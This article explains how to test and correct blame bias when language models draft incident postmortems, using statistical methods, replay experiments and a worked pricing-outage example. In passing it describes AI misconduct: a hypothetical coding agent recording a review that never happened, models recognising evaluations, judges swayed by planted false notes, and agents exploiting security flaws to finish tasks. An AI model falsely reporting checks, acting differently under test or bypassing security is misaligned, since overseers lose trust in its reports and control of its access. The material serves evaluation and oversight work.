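The thesis gives the typical range as 0.0 to 1.0, but ratings from 1 to 5 can only produce ratios from about 0.04 to 0.5. The ratio is highest when the driver gets 5 and the other five levels get 1 each, which gives 5/10. It is lowest when the driver gets 1 and the others get 5 each, which gives 1/26. Six equal ratings always give 1/6, or about 0.17. The example's 0.33 is almost two thirds of the way from the lowest possible value to the highest, rather than the one third implied by a range of 0.0 to 1.0.

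The thesis's average ratios also look different on the true scale:

| Trips | Model | Mean IAR | Position between lowest (0%) and highest (100%) possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | ChatGPT-4o | 0.362 | 70% |
| Private | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.311 | 59% |
| Work | ChatGPT-4o | 0.202 | 35% |
| Work | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.178 | 30% |
| Six equal ratings | – | 0.167 | 28% |

A ratio of 0.362 is more than twice the one sixth that equal ratings would give, though it may look low on a scale from 0 to 1. If the driver's rating was 5, the other levels averaged about 1.8, where 1 means no responsibility and 2 means low responsibility. On work trips, the driver's share was close to one sixth, but the models still rated the levels differently, giving the company the highest rating in 100 of the 144 cases.

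Some of the gap between private and work trips comes from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose a model gives the driver 5, the company 1 and the other four levels 2 each. The ratio is 5/14 = 0.36. If the driver works for a delivery company and the company's rating rises to 5, the ratio falls to 5/18 = 0.28, even though the driver's rating is still 5. Anyone using the ratio should report the operator's rating beside it. Subtracting 1 from every rating before dividing would make the scale run from 0 to 1, as Oguz intended, and would change the example's 0.33 to 4/9 = 0.44.

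Oguz reports that DeepSeek was significantly less focused on the individual than ChatGPT, but the published test results are inconsistent. With 72 answers per model, the test statistic for private trips (a Mann–Whitney U of 2,156) implies a p-value of about 0.08, not the reported value below 0.01. The means and standard deviations do support a difference. The test also treated the two sets of answers as independent, although both models read about the same crashes.

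### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired test for blame bias, six details are worth changing between the two versions of an incident, one at a time:

| Detail | Example of the two versions | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's role | Junior technician or senior engineer | State the same training and authority in both, since either could justify a different verdict |
| Human or AI | Employee or AI agent | Count changes in both directions |
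| Name | Named AI model or "an AI agent" | The style of a trace may still reveal the model |
| Developer | Analyst's own developer or another | Changing the label does not test for a preference based on style |
| Severity | Brief interruption or long outage | The operator must have known the same facts beforehand |
| Question | Two wordings of a request for causes | Both must ask for the same thing |

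Research on people gives little reason to expect that changing the actor from a human to an AI will always shift blame in the same direction. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more and another in which they blamed a human, a group and a robot to a similar degree.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, includes a medical question that is a good template for testing the effect of severity. A physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation, which either succeeds or kills the patient. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average when the patient lived and 0.88 when the patient died. The version with the death also gave the operation a lower risk, 2% instead of 8%, so people gave the safer decision the lower rating. A tester can copy this design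 by making the operator's reason for acting slightly better in the version with the worse outcome. If the model still judges that operator more harshly, the difference in reasons can't explain the harsher judgment.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) adds a comparison of judgements made before the outcome is known, after it is known, and after it is known with an instruction to ignore it. The last version would show whether the instruction is enough to correct the bias. The earlier studies it reviews found mixed results across model families and ways of prompting, so each organisation needs to test its own model.

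Changes to the question need the most care, because a model that gives different answers to "Who caused the outage?" and "Who deserves blame for it?" may be right both times. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives models separate tasks on responsibility and blame.

#### Counting the changed verdicts

Suppose a tester writes 200 incidents in two versions, one with a human operator and one with an AI agent, and records whether the model names the operator as the main cause. The results are:

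| | Blames the AI agent | Does not blame the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Blames the human** | 70 | 10 |
| **Does not blame the human** | 24 | 96 |

The model blames the human in 80 incidents and the AI agent in 94. The 70 incidents where it blames both add equally to the two totals, and the 96 where it blames neither add nothing. The whole difference of 14 therefore comes from the 34 pairs where the verdict changed. If the change of operator had no effect, each of those pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how surprising a split of 24 to 10 would then be:

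χ² = (24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) = 196/34 = 5.8.

Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 5.8 is evidence of an effect. An exact calculation gives p = 0.024. Treating the two sets of 200 verdicts as unrelated would give p = 0.16 and miss the effect.

The unchanged pairs affect the estimated size of the effect, though they don't show which way the model leans. A difference of 14 in 200 incidents is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 13. A tester who tries all six details has a 26% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 even if none of the details matters, assuming the tests are independent. For that tester, p = 0.024 is a reason to repeat the test on new incidents before drawing a conclusion.

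A large study shows why the direction of verdict changes matters more than their number. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were at fault. They rewrote each one with every combination of genders for the person asking and the other person. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict in 10.7% of comparisons. But when it judged the same text five times, between 7% and 10% of its verdicts differed from the majority, so many of the changes could have been random. Random changes would have favoured men and women about equally, but 3,502 changes favoured women and only 1,326 favoured men.

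The other person's gender mattered more than the gender of the person being judged. Across the four models, the odds of blame were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman, and 9% to 52% lower when the person being judged was a woman. Personal quarrels are very different from outages, but the result is a good reason to vary who was harmed as well as who made the mistake. An analyst model might judge the same error differently if it affected a hospital instead of a shop, even when the operator couldn't have known which it would affect.

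Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the posts. When they checked 50 rewrites, only 92% conveyed the intended gender of the person asking. Testers who use a model to write the second version should therefore compare the two versions line by line.

### Planting known causes

A paired test can't detect a model that blames the operator too much in both versions. To detect this bias, the tester needs incidents with known causes.

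Suppose a company creates 100 incidents in a test system. In 60 of them the cause is systemic. The operator follows the procedure correctly, but the tool's labels are wrong, so any competent operator would have caused the same outage. In the other 40 the cause is individual, because the tool and procedure work and the operator deliberately skips a check. The model gives these verdicts:

| Planted cause | Incidents | Blames the operator | Blames the system |
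|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic | 60 | 27 | 33 |
| Individual | 40 | 34 | 6 |

The model wrongly blames the operator in 27 of 60 systemic incidents (45%) and wrongly clears the operator in 6 of 40 individual incidents (15%). The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 33% to 58% and 7% to 29%. They don't overlap, so this model's errors lean towards blaming the operator. The intervals are wide, though, and halving their width would take about four times as many incidents.

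Counting only the verdicts could mislead, even when the true total is known. The model blamed the operator in 61 of 100 incidents, while the operator was at fault in 40. A model that ignored the evidence and blamed the operator in 24 of the 60 systemic incidents and 16 of the 40 individual ones would have the right total, but it would wrongly blame 40% of the innocent operators and clear 60% of those at fault.

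The total also depends on the mix of incidents. A formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), written for models that grade answers, applies here too:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Here p is the share of incidents in which the model blames the operator, and θ is the share with an individual cause. The model identifies a fraction q₁ of individual causes (0.85 in the example) and q₀ of systemic ones (0.55). With θ = 0.40, the formula gives p = 0.34 + 0.27 = 0.61. If 75% of the incidents had individual causes, the same model would blame the operator in 75% of them all and look unbiased. If 90% did, it would blame the operator in 81% and look lenient. The two error rates, 1 − q₁ and 1 − q₀, are more useful because they don't depend on the mix of causes, though they may change if the incidents become harder.

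Real failures often happen only when an operator's mistake combines with a systemic flaw, as in the S3 outage. A test should include such incidents as a separate group, where the correct answer names both. Otherwise, a model that has learned to choose one cause every time will score too well.

Most existing tests with planted causes can't measure false blame. *Who&When Pro* covers failures from 26 benchmarks, but each failure begins with an agent's error, so none is like the 60 systemic incidents in the example. A model that always blamed some agent would never be wrong to do so. The comparison by Hu and colleagues included defective tasks as well as faulty agents, so it could show that weaker models tended to excuse the agent. Xu and Gao found that planted faults can also leave clues in a trace's wording, so nobody should trust a model's score unless a simple word-based classifier fails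 the same test.

### Replaying real failures

Replaying failed runs can provide a reference for checking the analyst model's blame when nobody planted the failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from many points in failed runs and measured how often they went on to succeed. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 32 restarts from just before a step and in none of 32 from just after it, failure became much more likely at that step. In one run, this happened when the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the program.

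Shen and colleagues used these measurements to check four models that had read the traces and marked the first mistake. The main set contained 47 failures, averaging 331 restarts each. For 66% of the steps the models marked, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the step with the largest fall. A human annotator did not do much better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Any test of an analyst model should therefore include runs where nothing went wrong.

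A step that doesn't reduce the chance of success can still be a mistake. The measurement compares each action with what the same agent usually does. If the agent makes an error every time it reaches a certain point, its chance of success is already low before that point and doesn't fall when the error happens. An error in every run also suggests a flaw in the model, its instructions or its tools. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually, without one step accounting for most of the loss. A postmortem that names a single decisive mistake in such a run is wrong, even if the mistake was real.

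Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue for making such tests a standard of evidence. Under their November 2026 proposal, anyone who says that an agent failed because of something in its history should support this with an executed counterfactual. The investigator freezes the system partway through the run, including its files and running programs, changes one thing in the history that the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. The comparison is a run from the same point with the history unchanged. There are four kinds of change:

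- repairing an earlier error
- keeping a passage but attributing it to a different source, such as the user instead of the agent
- replacing a passage with neutral text of the same length
- inserting an error where there was none

If a postmortem blames an agent for following a false statement from an earlier step, the investigator can correct the statement and rerun the agent. If the agent still fails at the same rate, that would count against the explanation.

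Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want investigators to measure whether the restored system behaves like the original. In their test, they restored five exact copies of each of 24 saved states in a system whose tools sometimes failed at random. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring it removed the differences. The task's final result was the same throughout, so the practical importance of the differences is unclear. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the full proposal to an agent's failure.

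#### Varying the model, instructions and tools separately

Companies need to know whether to repair the agent or something around it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a food-delivery company investigates its customer-service agent. Where feasible, the company replays a confirmed failure and independently varies the model, the instructions (including company policy) and the tools.

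Suppose the agent refuses a refund the customer is owed. If it still refuses after someone corrects an ambiguous policy, but a different model pays the refund under the original policy, the evidence points to the agent's model. If the agent pays once the policy is corrected, the policy contributed. Either change might work on its own, which would mean the failure needed both the ambiguous policy and a model that misread it. *CARE* allows for this by keeping a "multi-cause or unknown" label for failures whose cause the company can't isolate. Only failures attributed to the model become training data, and the company repairs faulty policies and tools separately.

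The rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of this process. That is encouraging, but the experiments tested the retrained agent, not the accuracy of the attributions.

### What replay cannot settle

One successful rerun after a change is weak evidence that the change helped, because an agent may succeed by chance. In the failed tasks that Shen and colleagues studied, a fresh attempt succeeded about 44% of the time. Investigators can't always remove this randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model run by an outside provider, none of the four replies they could compare matched, although all 34 matched on a server they controlled. Users of commercial models should therefore run both the changed and unchanged versions many times and compare success rates.

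*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule, under which a step is responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. More than one step can qualify, which suits failures with several contributing factors. But each extra replacement adds another chance of a lucky success. If each had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, five replacements would produce at least one success 41% of the time.

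Replay can also miss two causes when either alone would have produced the failure. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's record, and a faulty clean-up program would have deleted it that night anyway. Removing either cause still leaves the record deleted, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. The investigator has to remove both together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles interacting causes with the Shapley value, which averages a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. In the deletion example, this assigns half of the effect to each cause.

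The wrong input and the missing check would also get half each for the S3 outage, but both were necessary there, so fixing either would have prevented it. Saving the customer's record requires fixing both of its causes, because either was enough to lose it. Since equal shares don't show this difference, a postmortem should report what happened when the investigator removed each cause and each combination of causes, as well as any shares.

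Some episodes can't be rerun accurately. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services among the obstacles. Even in controlled coding tasks, Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs exactly.

Organisational causes are even harder to test by replay. An investigator can restore a human approval step and see whether it would have stopped the agent, but can't rerun the budget meeting where managers decided to remove it, or undo a hiring freeze to see whether a better-staffed team would have noticed the problem. An organisation that accepts only causes confirmed by replay will favour those closest to the agent, which brings back operator-blame bias. Causes that can't be replayed need other evidence, such as interviews and planning documents, and the postmortem should say that they couldn't be tested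 by replay.

### Confounds, test awareness and biased scorers

A stray opinion in the record can have a larger effect than the detail under test. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four models that judged whether agents had completed their tasks. The judges could inspect files, query databases and run code. A false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success. In most cases where one of the two Claude judges switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one, it had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

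A comparison between paired versions of an incident is invalid if only one version contains a line such as "suspected operator error". Brown and colleagues used two controls that are easy to copy. They ran each version three times and took the majority verdict, and they compared some notes with a neutral note of the same length to separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the extra text. Testers should also start a new conversation for every version and keep an agent's position in the chain fixed, because position alone can make an agent's reports look self-excusing.

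Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of the six models it studied, simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. But it also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

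The main risk in blame tests is that a model writes a more balanced analysis of an obviously artificial incident than it would of a real one. Both versions in a paired test look equally artificial, so a model's awareness that it is being tested is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. That awareness could more seriously distort error rates measured with planted causes. Testers can reduce the risk by adapting old incidents, using the same instructions and record format as in normal work, and mixing the tests with real requests.

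Large tests usually need another model to read the drafts and record whether each one blames the operator, and this scorer can be biased too. Suppose it flags 90% of the drafts that blame the operator and 20% of those that don't. If 30% of drafts blame the operator, it will flag 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 41% of all drafts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct this figure by estimating the scorer's error rates from a sample of drafts that people have also labelled. Here the corrected rate is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30. The confidence interval should include the uncertainty from both that sample and the test.

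The correction fails if the scorer treats the two versions of an incident differently. If it wrongly flags 20% of drafts about people but 30% of drafts about AI agents, it will report 41% for people and 48% for agents even when the true figure is 30% for both. The scorer alone would then have produced a 7-point difference, as large as the one in the example for McNemar's test. Replacing "the technician" and "the AI agent" with "the operator" before scoring removes the most obvious clue to which version is being scored. *CARE* similarly hides from its judges which version of the agent produced each conversation. Since other clues may remain, people should label a sample of drafts from each version and measure the scorer's error rates separately.

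## Correcting a draft without hiding what individuals did

Even an analyst model that does well in tests will sometimes write a draft that blames the wrong person or vaguely blames "culture". Someone then has to revise the draft, and they can overcorrect by deleting the description of what individuals did.

The way a report describes an accident can affect what its readers decide to do. In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave each of 93 construction staff one of three reports on the same real accident. A worker had knocked a heavy tool off a scaffold, and it fell eight floors without hurting anyone. The company's original report focused on the workers' errors. Heraghty wrote the other two, one about weaknesses in how the site organised the work and one giving each person's account in full.

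The readers then suggested ways to prevent a recurrence. Suggestions about the people involved made up 27.6% of responses to the original report, 8% of those to the systems version and 5.2% of those to the version with everyone's accounts. Only readers of the original proposed punishment, including the immediate dismissal of the crew. Of the original's 27 people-focused responses, 15 were remarks such as "Workers should have used the tool lanyards" and 12 were remedies. The systems version drew 2 such remedies, and the version with everyone's accounts drew 1.

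The new versions also included background facts missing from the original, so the experiment can't separate the effect of style from the effect of the added facts. This limitation matters less to someone revising a draft, because a good revision changes both.

### A draft that blames an engineer

Suppose an online shop overcharges its customers, and an analyst model writes this draft:

> On Thursday afternoon an engineer carelessly released an untested change to the pricing service. The change rounded prices up, and 1,900 customers paid too much. The engineer ignored a warning from the release tool and failed to act until customers complained. The root cause was human error, made worse by a poor safety culture. We will retrain the engineer and remind all staff to follow the release checklist.

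The incident is invented, and its record has seven entries:

1. At 16:05 the engineer released the change, which contained a rounding error the engineer had written.
2. The release checklist requires the full set of tests and a review by a colleague.
3. The engineer ran only a short set of tests. An unrelated fault had stopped the full set from running for nine days, and all 15 releases in that time relied on the short set.
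4. The engineer ticked the box for a colleague's review, but nobody had reviewed the change. Colleagues had reviewed the other 14 releases.
5. The release tool displayed a warning at 16:06. It had displayed the same warning after each of the previous 40 releases.
6. Customer support passed on the first complaint at 16:24, and the engineer reversed the change at 16:31. No alarm monitors prices.
7. The next day a colleague repaired the full set of tests and ran it on the faulty change. It caught the rounding error.

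### Revising the account

**Separating observations from causes and verdicts.** The release and the overcharging are observations that the record supports. "Untested" is false, because the engineer ran the short tests. "Ignored a warning" implies that the engineer noticed the warning and chose to do nothing, but the record shows only that the tool displayed it. "Failed to act" suggests delay, but the engineer reversed the change seven minutes after the first complaint. "Carelessly" is a verdict that no entry in the record supports.

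Calling a missing step a cause requires evidence that the step would have changed the outcome. Entry 7 provides that evidence for the full tests. The record contains none for the review, and a reviewer might also have missed the error. The revised draft can therefore list the missing tests as a cause and the missing review only as a possible cause.

**One correction is to ask what made each action reasonable at the time.** The whole team was releasing with the short tests, and an engineer learns very little from a warning that appears after every release. The missing review is harder to explain, because the other 14 releases were reviewed. Someone has to ask the engineer about it, which a model reading a fixed record can't do.

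*A Guide to High-Quality Incident Information Collection from Interviews*, from the Construction Safety Research Alliance, explains how to ask such questions without accusing anyone. It recommends that the interviewer first let the person describe the whole day, then ask "what" and "how" questions, because "why" can sound confrontational. Here, "How do you normally get a pricing change reviewed?" and "What was different on Thursday?" would work better than "Why did you tick the box?" A model could draft these questions. The advice is based on practice and interview research, but it is not known whether it leads to more accurate findings.

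Suppose the answers, checked against the staff calendar and the release form, add an eighth entry:

8. The usual reviewer of pricing code had gone home, and a sale was due to start at 17:00. The form rejects any release without the tick. Two other engineers who had reviewed pricing changes before were still at work.

This makes the engineer's choice easier to understand, but the engineer did have an alternative.

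**Each systemic claim needs evidence.** The record supports three specific conditions: the full tests had not run for nine days, the form let the author of a change vouch for its review, and nothing monitored prices. No entry supports "a poor safety culture", and none shows why the tests stayed broken. Writing "management neglected the tests" would repeat the draft's original mistake at the management level, so the revision should leave the reason as an open question for the team's manager.

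Requiring the model to cite numbered entries has some experimental support from Ma and colleagues, but a person still has to check the citations.

**Keep the individual's action in the account.** An overcautious editor might now write that "gaps in the release process allowed a pricing error to reach customers". Readers would not learn from this that someone had recorded a review that never took place. A better revision is:

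> At 16:05 an engineer released a pricing change that contained a rounding error, and 1,900 customers paid too much before the engineer reversed it at 16:31 (1, 6). The full tests would have caught the error (7), but they had not run for nine days and the whole team was releasing without them (3). The engineer also recorded a colleague's review that had not taken place (4). The usual reviewer had gone home, a sale was about to start, and the form rejects a release without a recorded review, but two other suitable reviewers were at work (8). We don't know whether a review would have caught the error. No alarm monitors prices, so we first learned of the problem from a complaint (6). We don't yet know why the tests stayed broken.

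The revision gives a fuller account of what the engineer did without calling the engineer careless. It includes the false review, the engineer's most serious action, which the original draft left out.

### Matching each remedy to a cause

Neither of the draft's remedies fits the record. The engineer knew about the review rule, so retraining would teach nothing new. A reminder to follow the checklist would have told staff to run tests that didn't work. The revised account leads to different remedies:

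| Contributing factor | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The full tests had not run for nine days | Block releases while the full tests are down, unless a named manager approves an exception |
| The author of a change could vouch for its review | Accept a review only from the reviewer's own account |
| Nothing monitored prices | Add an alarm for sudden changes in the average price |
| The engineer recorded a false review | Have the manager discuss it with the engineer, separately from the postmortem |

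The repeated warning has no remedy yet, because nobody has established whether it had anything to do with pricing.

The last row keeps accountability without turning the postmortem into a disciplinary document. CSRA advises interviewers neither to assign blame nor to promise that there will be no consequences. Any individual responsibility should emerge from the later analysis.

Matching remedies to causes is sensible, but there is little evidence about which remedies work best. The same is true of the hospital recommendations that Lea and colleagues graded.

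### How a no-blame rule can hide causes

*The Unintended Consequences of No Blame Ideology for Incident Investigation* (Sherratt, 2023) analysed 34 simulated investigation interviews with construction safety experts. Interviewers who applied a no-blame rule dogmatically became reluctant to explore what people had done and decided. They concentrated on objects, paperwork and procedures, which they could criticise without upsetting anyone. Sherratt calls this "New Blame". In extreme cases, investigators treat the accident almost as an act of God, caused by diffuse conditions that nobody is responsible for or can learn from.

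The pattern was an unexpected finding in a larger project on cognitive bias in interviews. A close reading of simulated interviews can show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is in real investigations or how often it leads to a wrong conclusion.

CSRA accepts that the conditions investigators find this way, such as production pressure or poor supervision, may be real causes, but the investigators don't learn how the workers were involved. In the pricing example, an investigator who asked only about the form would learn that it accepts false ticks, but not that two other reviewers were available. In a shorter checklist, CSRA warns that trying to blame and trying not to blame can both bias an interviewer's questions.

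A model told to write a "blameless" postmortem could make the same mistake, though this seems to be untested. An organisation could test it by giving a model the pricing record several times with "blameless" in the request and several times without, then counting how many drafts in each set mention the false review. It may also be safer to replace "Do not blame anyone" with a request to describe, in neutral words, what each person did and under what conditions.

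### When the operator is an AI agent

Suppose a coding agent had released the pricing change and ticked the box. A blameless postmortem assumes that the people involved had good intentions. Making the same assumption about the agent would rule out one of the most likely causes, that the model tends to report checks it has not made. Every copy of the model could share this tendency and show it in tasks that have no review form, so changing the form would fix the pricing process without correcting the model.

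The usual reason for avoiding blame is that people who fear punishment keep quiet. That reason is also weaker for agents, because an agent has no job to lose and investigators can compare its report with its trace. The case for blameless treatment still holds for the people who wrote the agent's instructions or gave it permission to release changes, since they could lose their jobs.

Asking why an action made sense can mislead when the action was an AI agent's. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents can behave in ways people would never have expected, and that more capable models may be even harder to reason about. His main example is a set of security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He points out that we would call it unreasonable for a colleague to use unknown software flaws to get past the company's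 security and finish a task.

An analyst might attribute the agent's false tick to the pressure of the 17:00 sale, because that pressure would explain the same act by a person. Reruns can test this explanation. If the agent ticks the box falsely in 12 of 20 runs with the deadline and 11 of 20 without it, the deadline explains little. If another model never does so under the same instructions, that is evidence that the cause lies in the first model. The analyst should then describe the model's tendency plainly in the postmortem, and also examine why the company let the agent vouch for its own reviews.

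### Training a model to argue from both roles

Li and colleagues, whose benchmark showed that models judge a failure differently as actor and as observer, also tried to correct this difference. Their method, ReTAS, trains a model to argue from its assigned role, check that argument against the evidence, and then choose a cause. They used their question-answering cases, in which the cause of any failure was known. Each case was labelled "external" (missing evidence), "internal" (faulty reasoning), or "correct" (no failure).

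The training had three stages:

1. GPT-5.1, which knew the right label, wrote two examples of reasoning for every question, one from a defensive actor and one from a critical reviewer. The reviewer might begin by calling the agent incompetent, then notice that a table was missing, and conclude that the agent was not at fault. Both examples had to end with the same label.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate these examples.
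3. They then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each question and earned rewards for the format, the right label and the right final answer, weighted 1, 2 and 4.

In the table, "asymmetry" is the percentage of cases in which the model blamed circumstances as the actor but the agent as the observer.

| Method | Financial questions: accuracy | Asymmetry | Database questions: accuracy | Asymmetry |
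|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single view | 51.2% | – | 33.0% | – |
| Qwen3-4B with an opposing reviewer | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with the three-step prompt, untrained | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |
| GLM-4.6, single view | 43.7% | – | 35.1% | – |
| GLM-4.6 with an opposing reviewer | 43.1% | 24.8% | 34.2% | 18.3% |

Simply adding an opposing reviewer did not reliably improve accuracy. It raised accuracy on both sets by 1 to 8 points for two larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B. It slightly lowered accuracy on both sets for GLM-4.6, which changed its verdict when its role changed in 52.7% of the financial cases.

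ReTAS did much better, but some of the role effect remained. Its verdict still changed with the role, in one direction or another, in 12.4% of financial cases and 21.9% of database cases.

The 61.4% on the database test set is also below the 65.0% that a model with no asymmetry would have scored by always answering "correct", since 672 of the 1,034 cases had no failure. On the financial questions, the best constant answer would have scored only 42.1%, so the 71.2% there is a real improvement.

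Most organisations won't train their own analyst, so the untrained three-step prompt is the more practical result. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.4 and 12.8 points over a single view. Li and colleagues report consistent gains over the opposing reviewer in models of up to 32 billion parameters. A similar postmortem prompt would have the model write the best case for the operator, the best case against, and then a conclusion that cites the record.

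Postmortems are harder than these tasks, which assigned each failure one of only two causes. A case with missing evidence was labeled external even if the agent had also reasoned badly, so ReTAS was not trained to answer "both". The pricing incident had both causes, as most real incidents do.

ReTAS also reduced the asymmetry on the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, from 29 to 11 of the 100 agent-agent traces. It also blamed the agent less often when the other party was a human user, which Li and colleagues describe as following the evidence. But the benchmark has no correct answers, so the model may only have become more lenient.

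### Who should write the postmortem

Correcting a model's draft assumes that a model should write one. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a tool to draft postmortems for human authors. The tool combined incident data with discussions from the chat service Slack, marked the text a model had written, and cited sources such as individual messages. Datadog wanted authors to stay in control because it regards learning as the main purpose of writing a postmortem.

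GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recalled exact events well. Human authors were better at describing the wider technical system and the next steps, partly because the models had no data about the infrastructure. The models also sometimes relied on early statements that the investigation had since corrected, such as a message that an incident affected all regions when it affected only one. An early suspicion about an engineer could remain in a draft in the same way.

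In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein accepts that models can gather the material for a postmortem but argues that people should write it. Trying to explain an incident in their own words shows them where their understanding is weak. A model's draft lets them skip this step, and people who want to save effort are unlikely to check it closely. A plausible but wrong postmortem may never cause a visible problem, whereas faulty code usually fails a test. Hochstein adds that the models won't talk to the people involved.

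An experiment at Google supports part of each position. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had security analysts compare summaries of 50 real incidents. The analysts preferred the human summary to one by Gemini 1.5 Flash in 61% of comparisons, and found factual errors in the model's version in 42%. One of the model's summaries credited a support engineer with a security analyst's advice. In a postmortem, the same kind of mistake could attribute an action to the wrong person.

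Summaries that analysts edited from a model's draft did much better. Two other analysts preferred them to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 11%. But the original writers produced their summaries during ordinary work, while the editors knew they were in a study, so extra care may explain some of the difference. The summaries were also only a few sentences long, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is far behind current models.

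The editors typically changed about a quarter of the draft's text. That may be enough to correct facts, but an editor could easily fix the details of the pricing draft and still leave "human error" as its explanation.

Neither Datadog nor Kramer and colleagues measured what postmortem writers learned, so Hochstein's main argument remains untested. A fair test would randomly assign engineers to write a postmortem or edit a model's draft, then ask them a month later how the system failed and what could make it fail again. Until then, a reasonable compromise is for the model to assemble the timeline with citations, and for someone who worked on the incident to write their own explanation of its causes before reading the model's.
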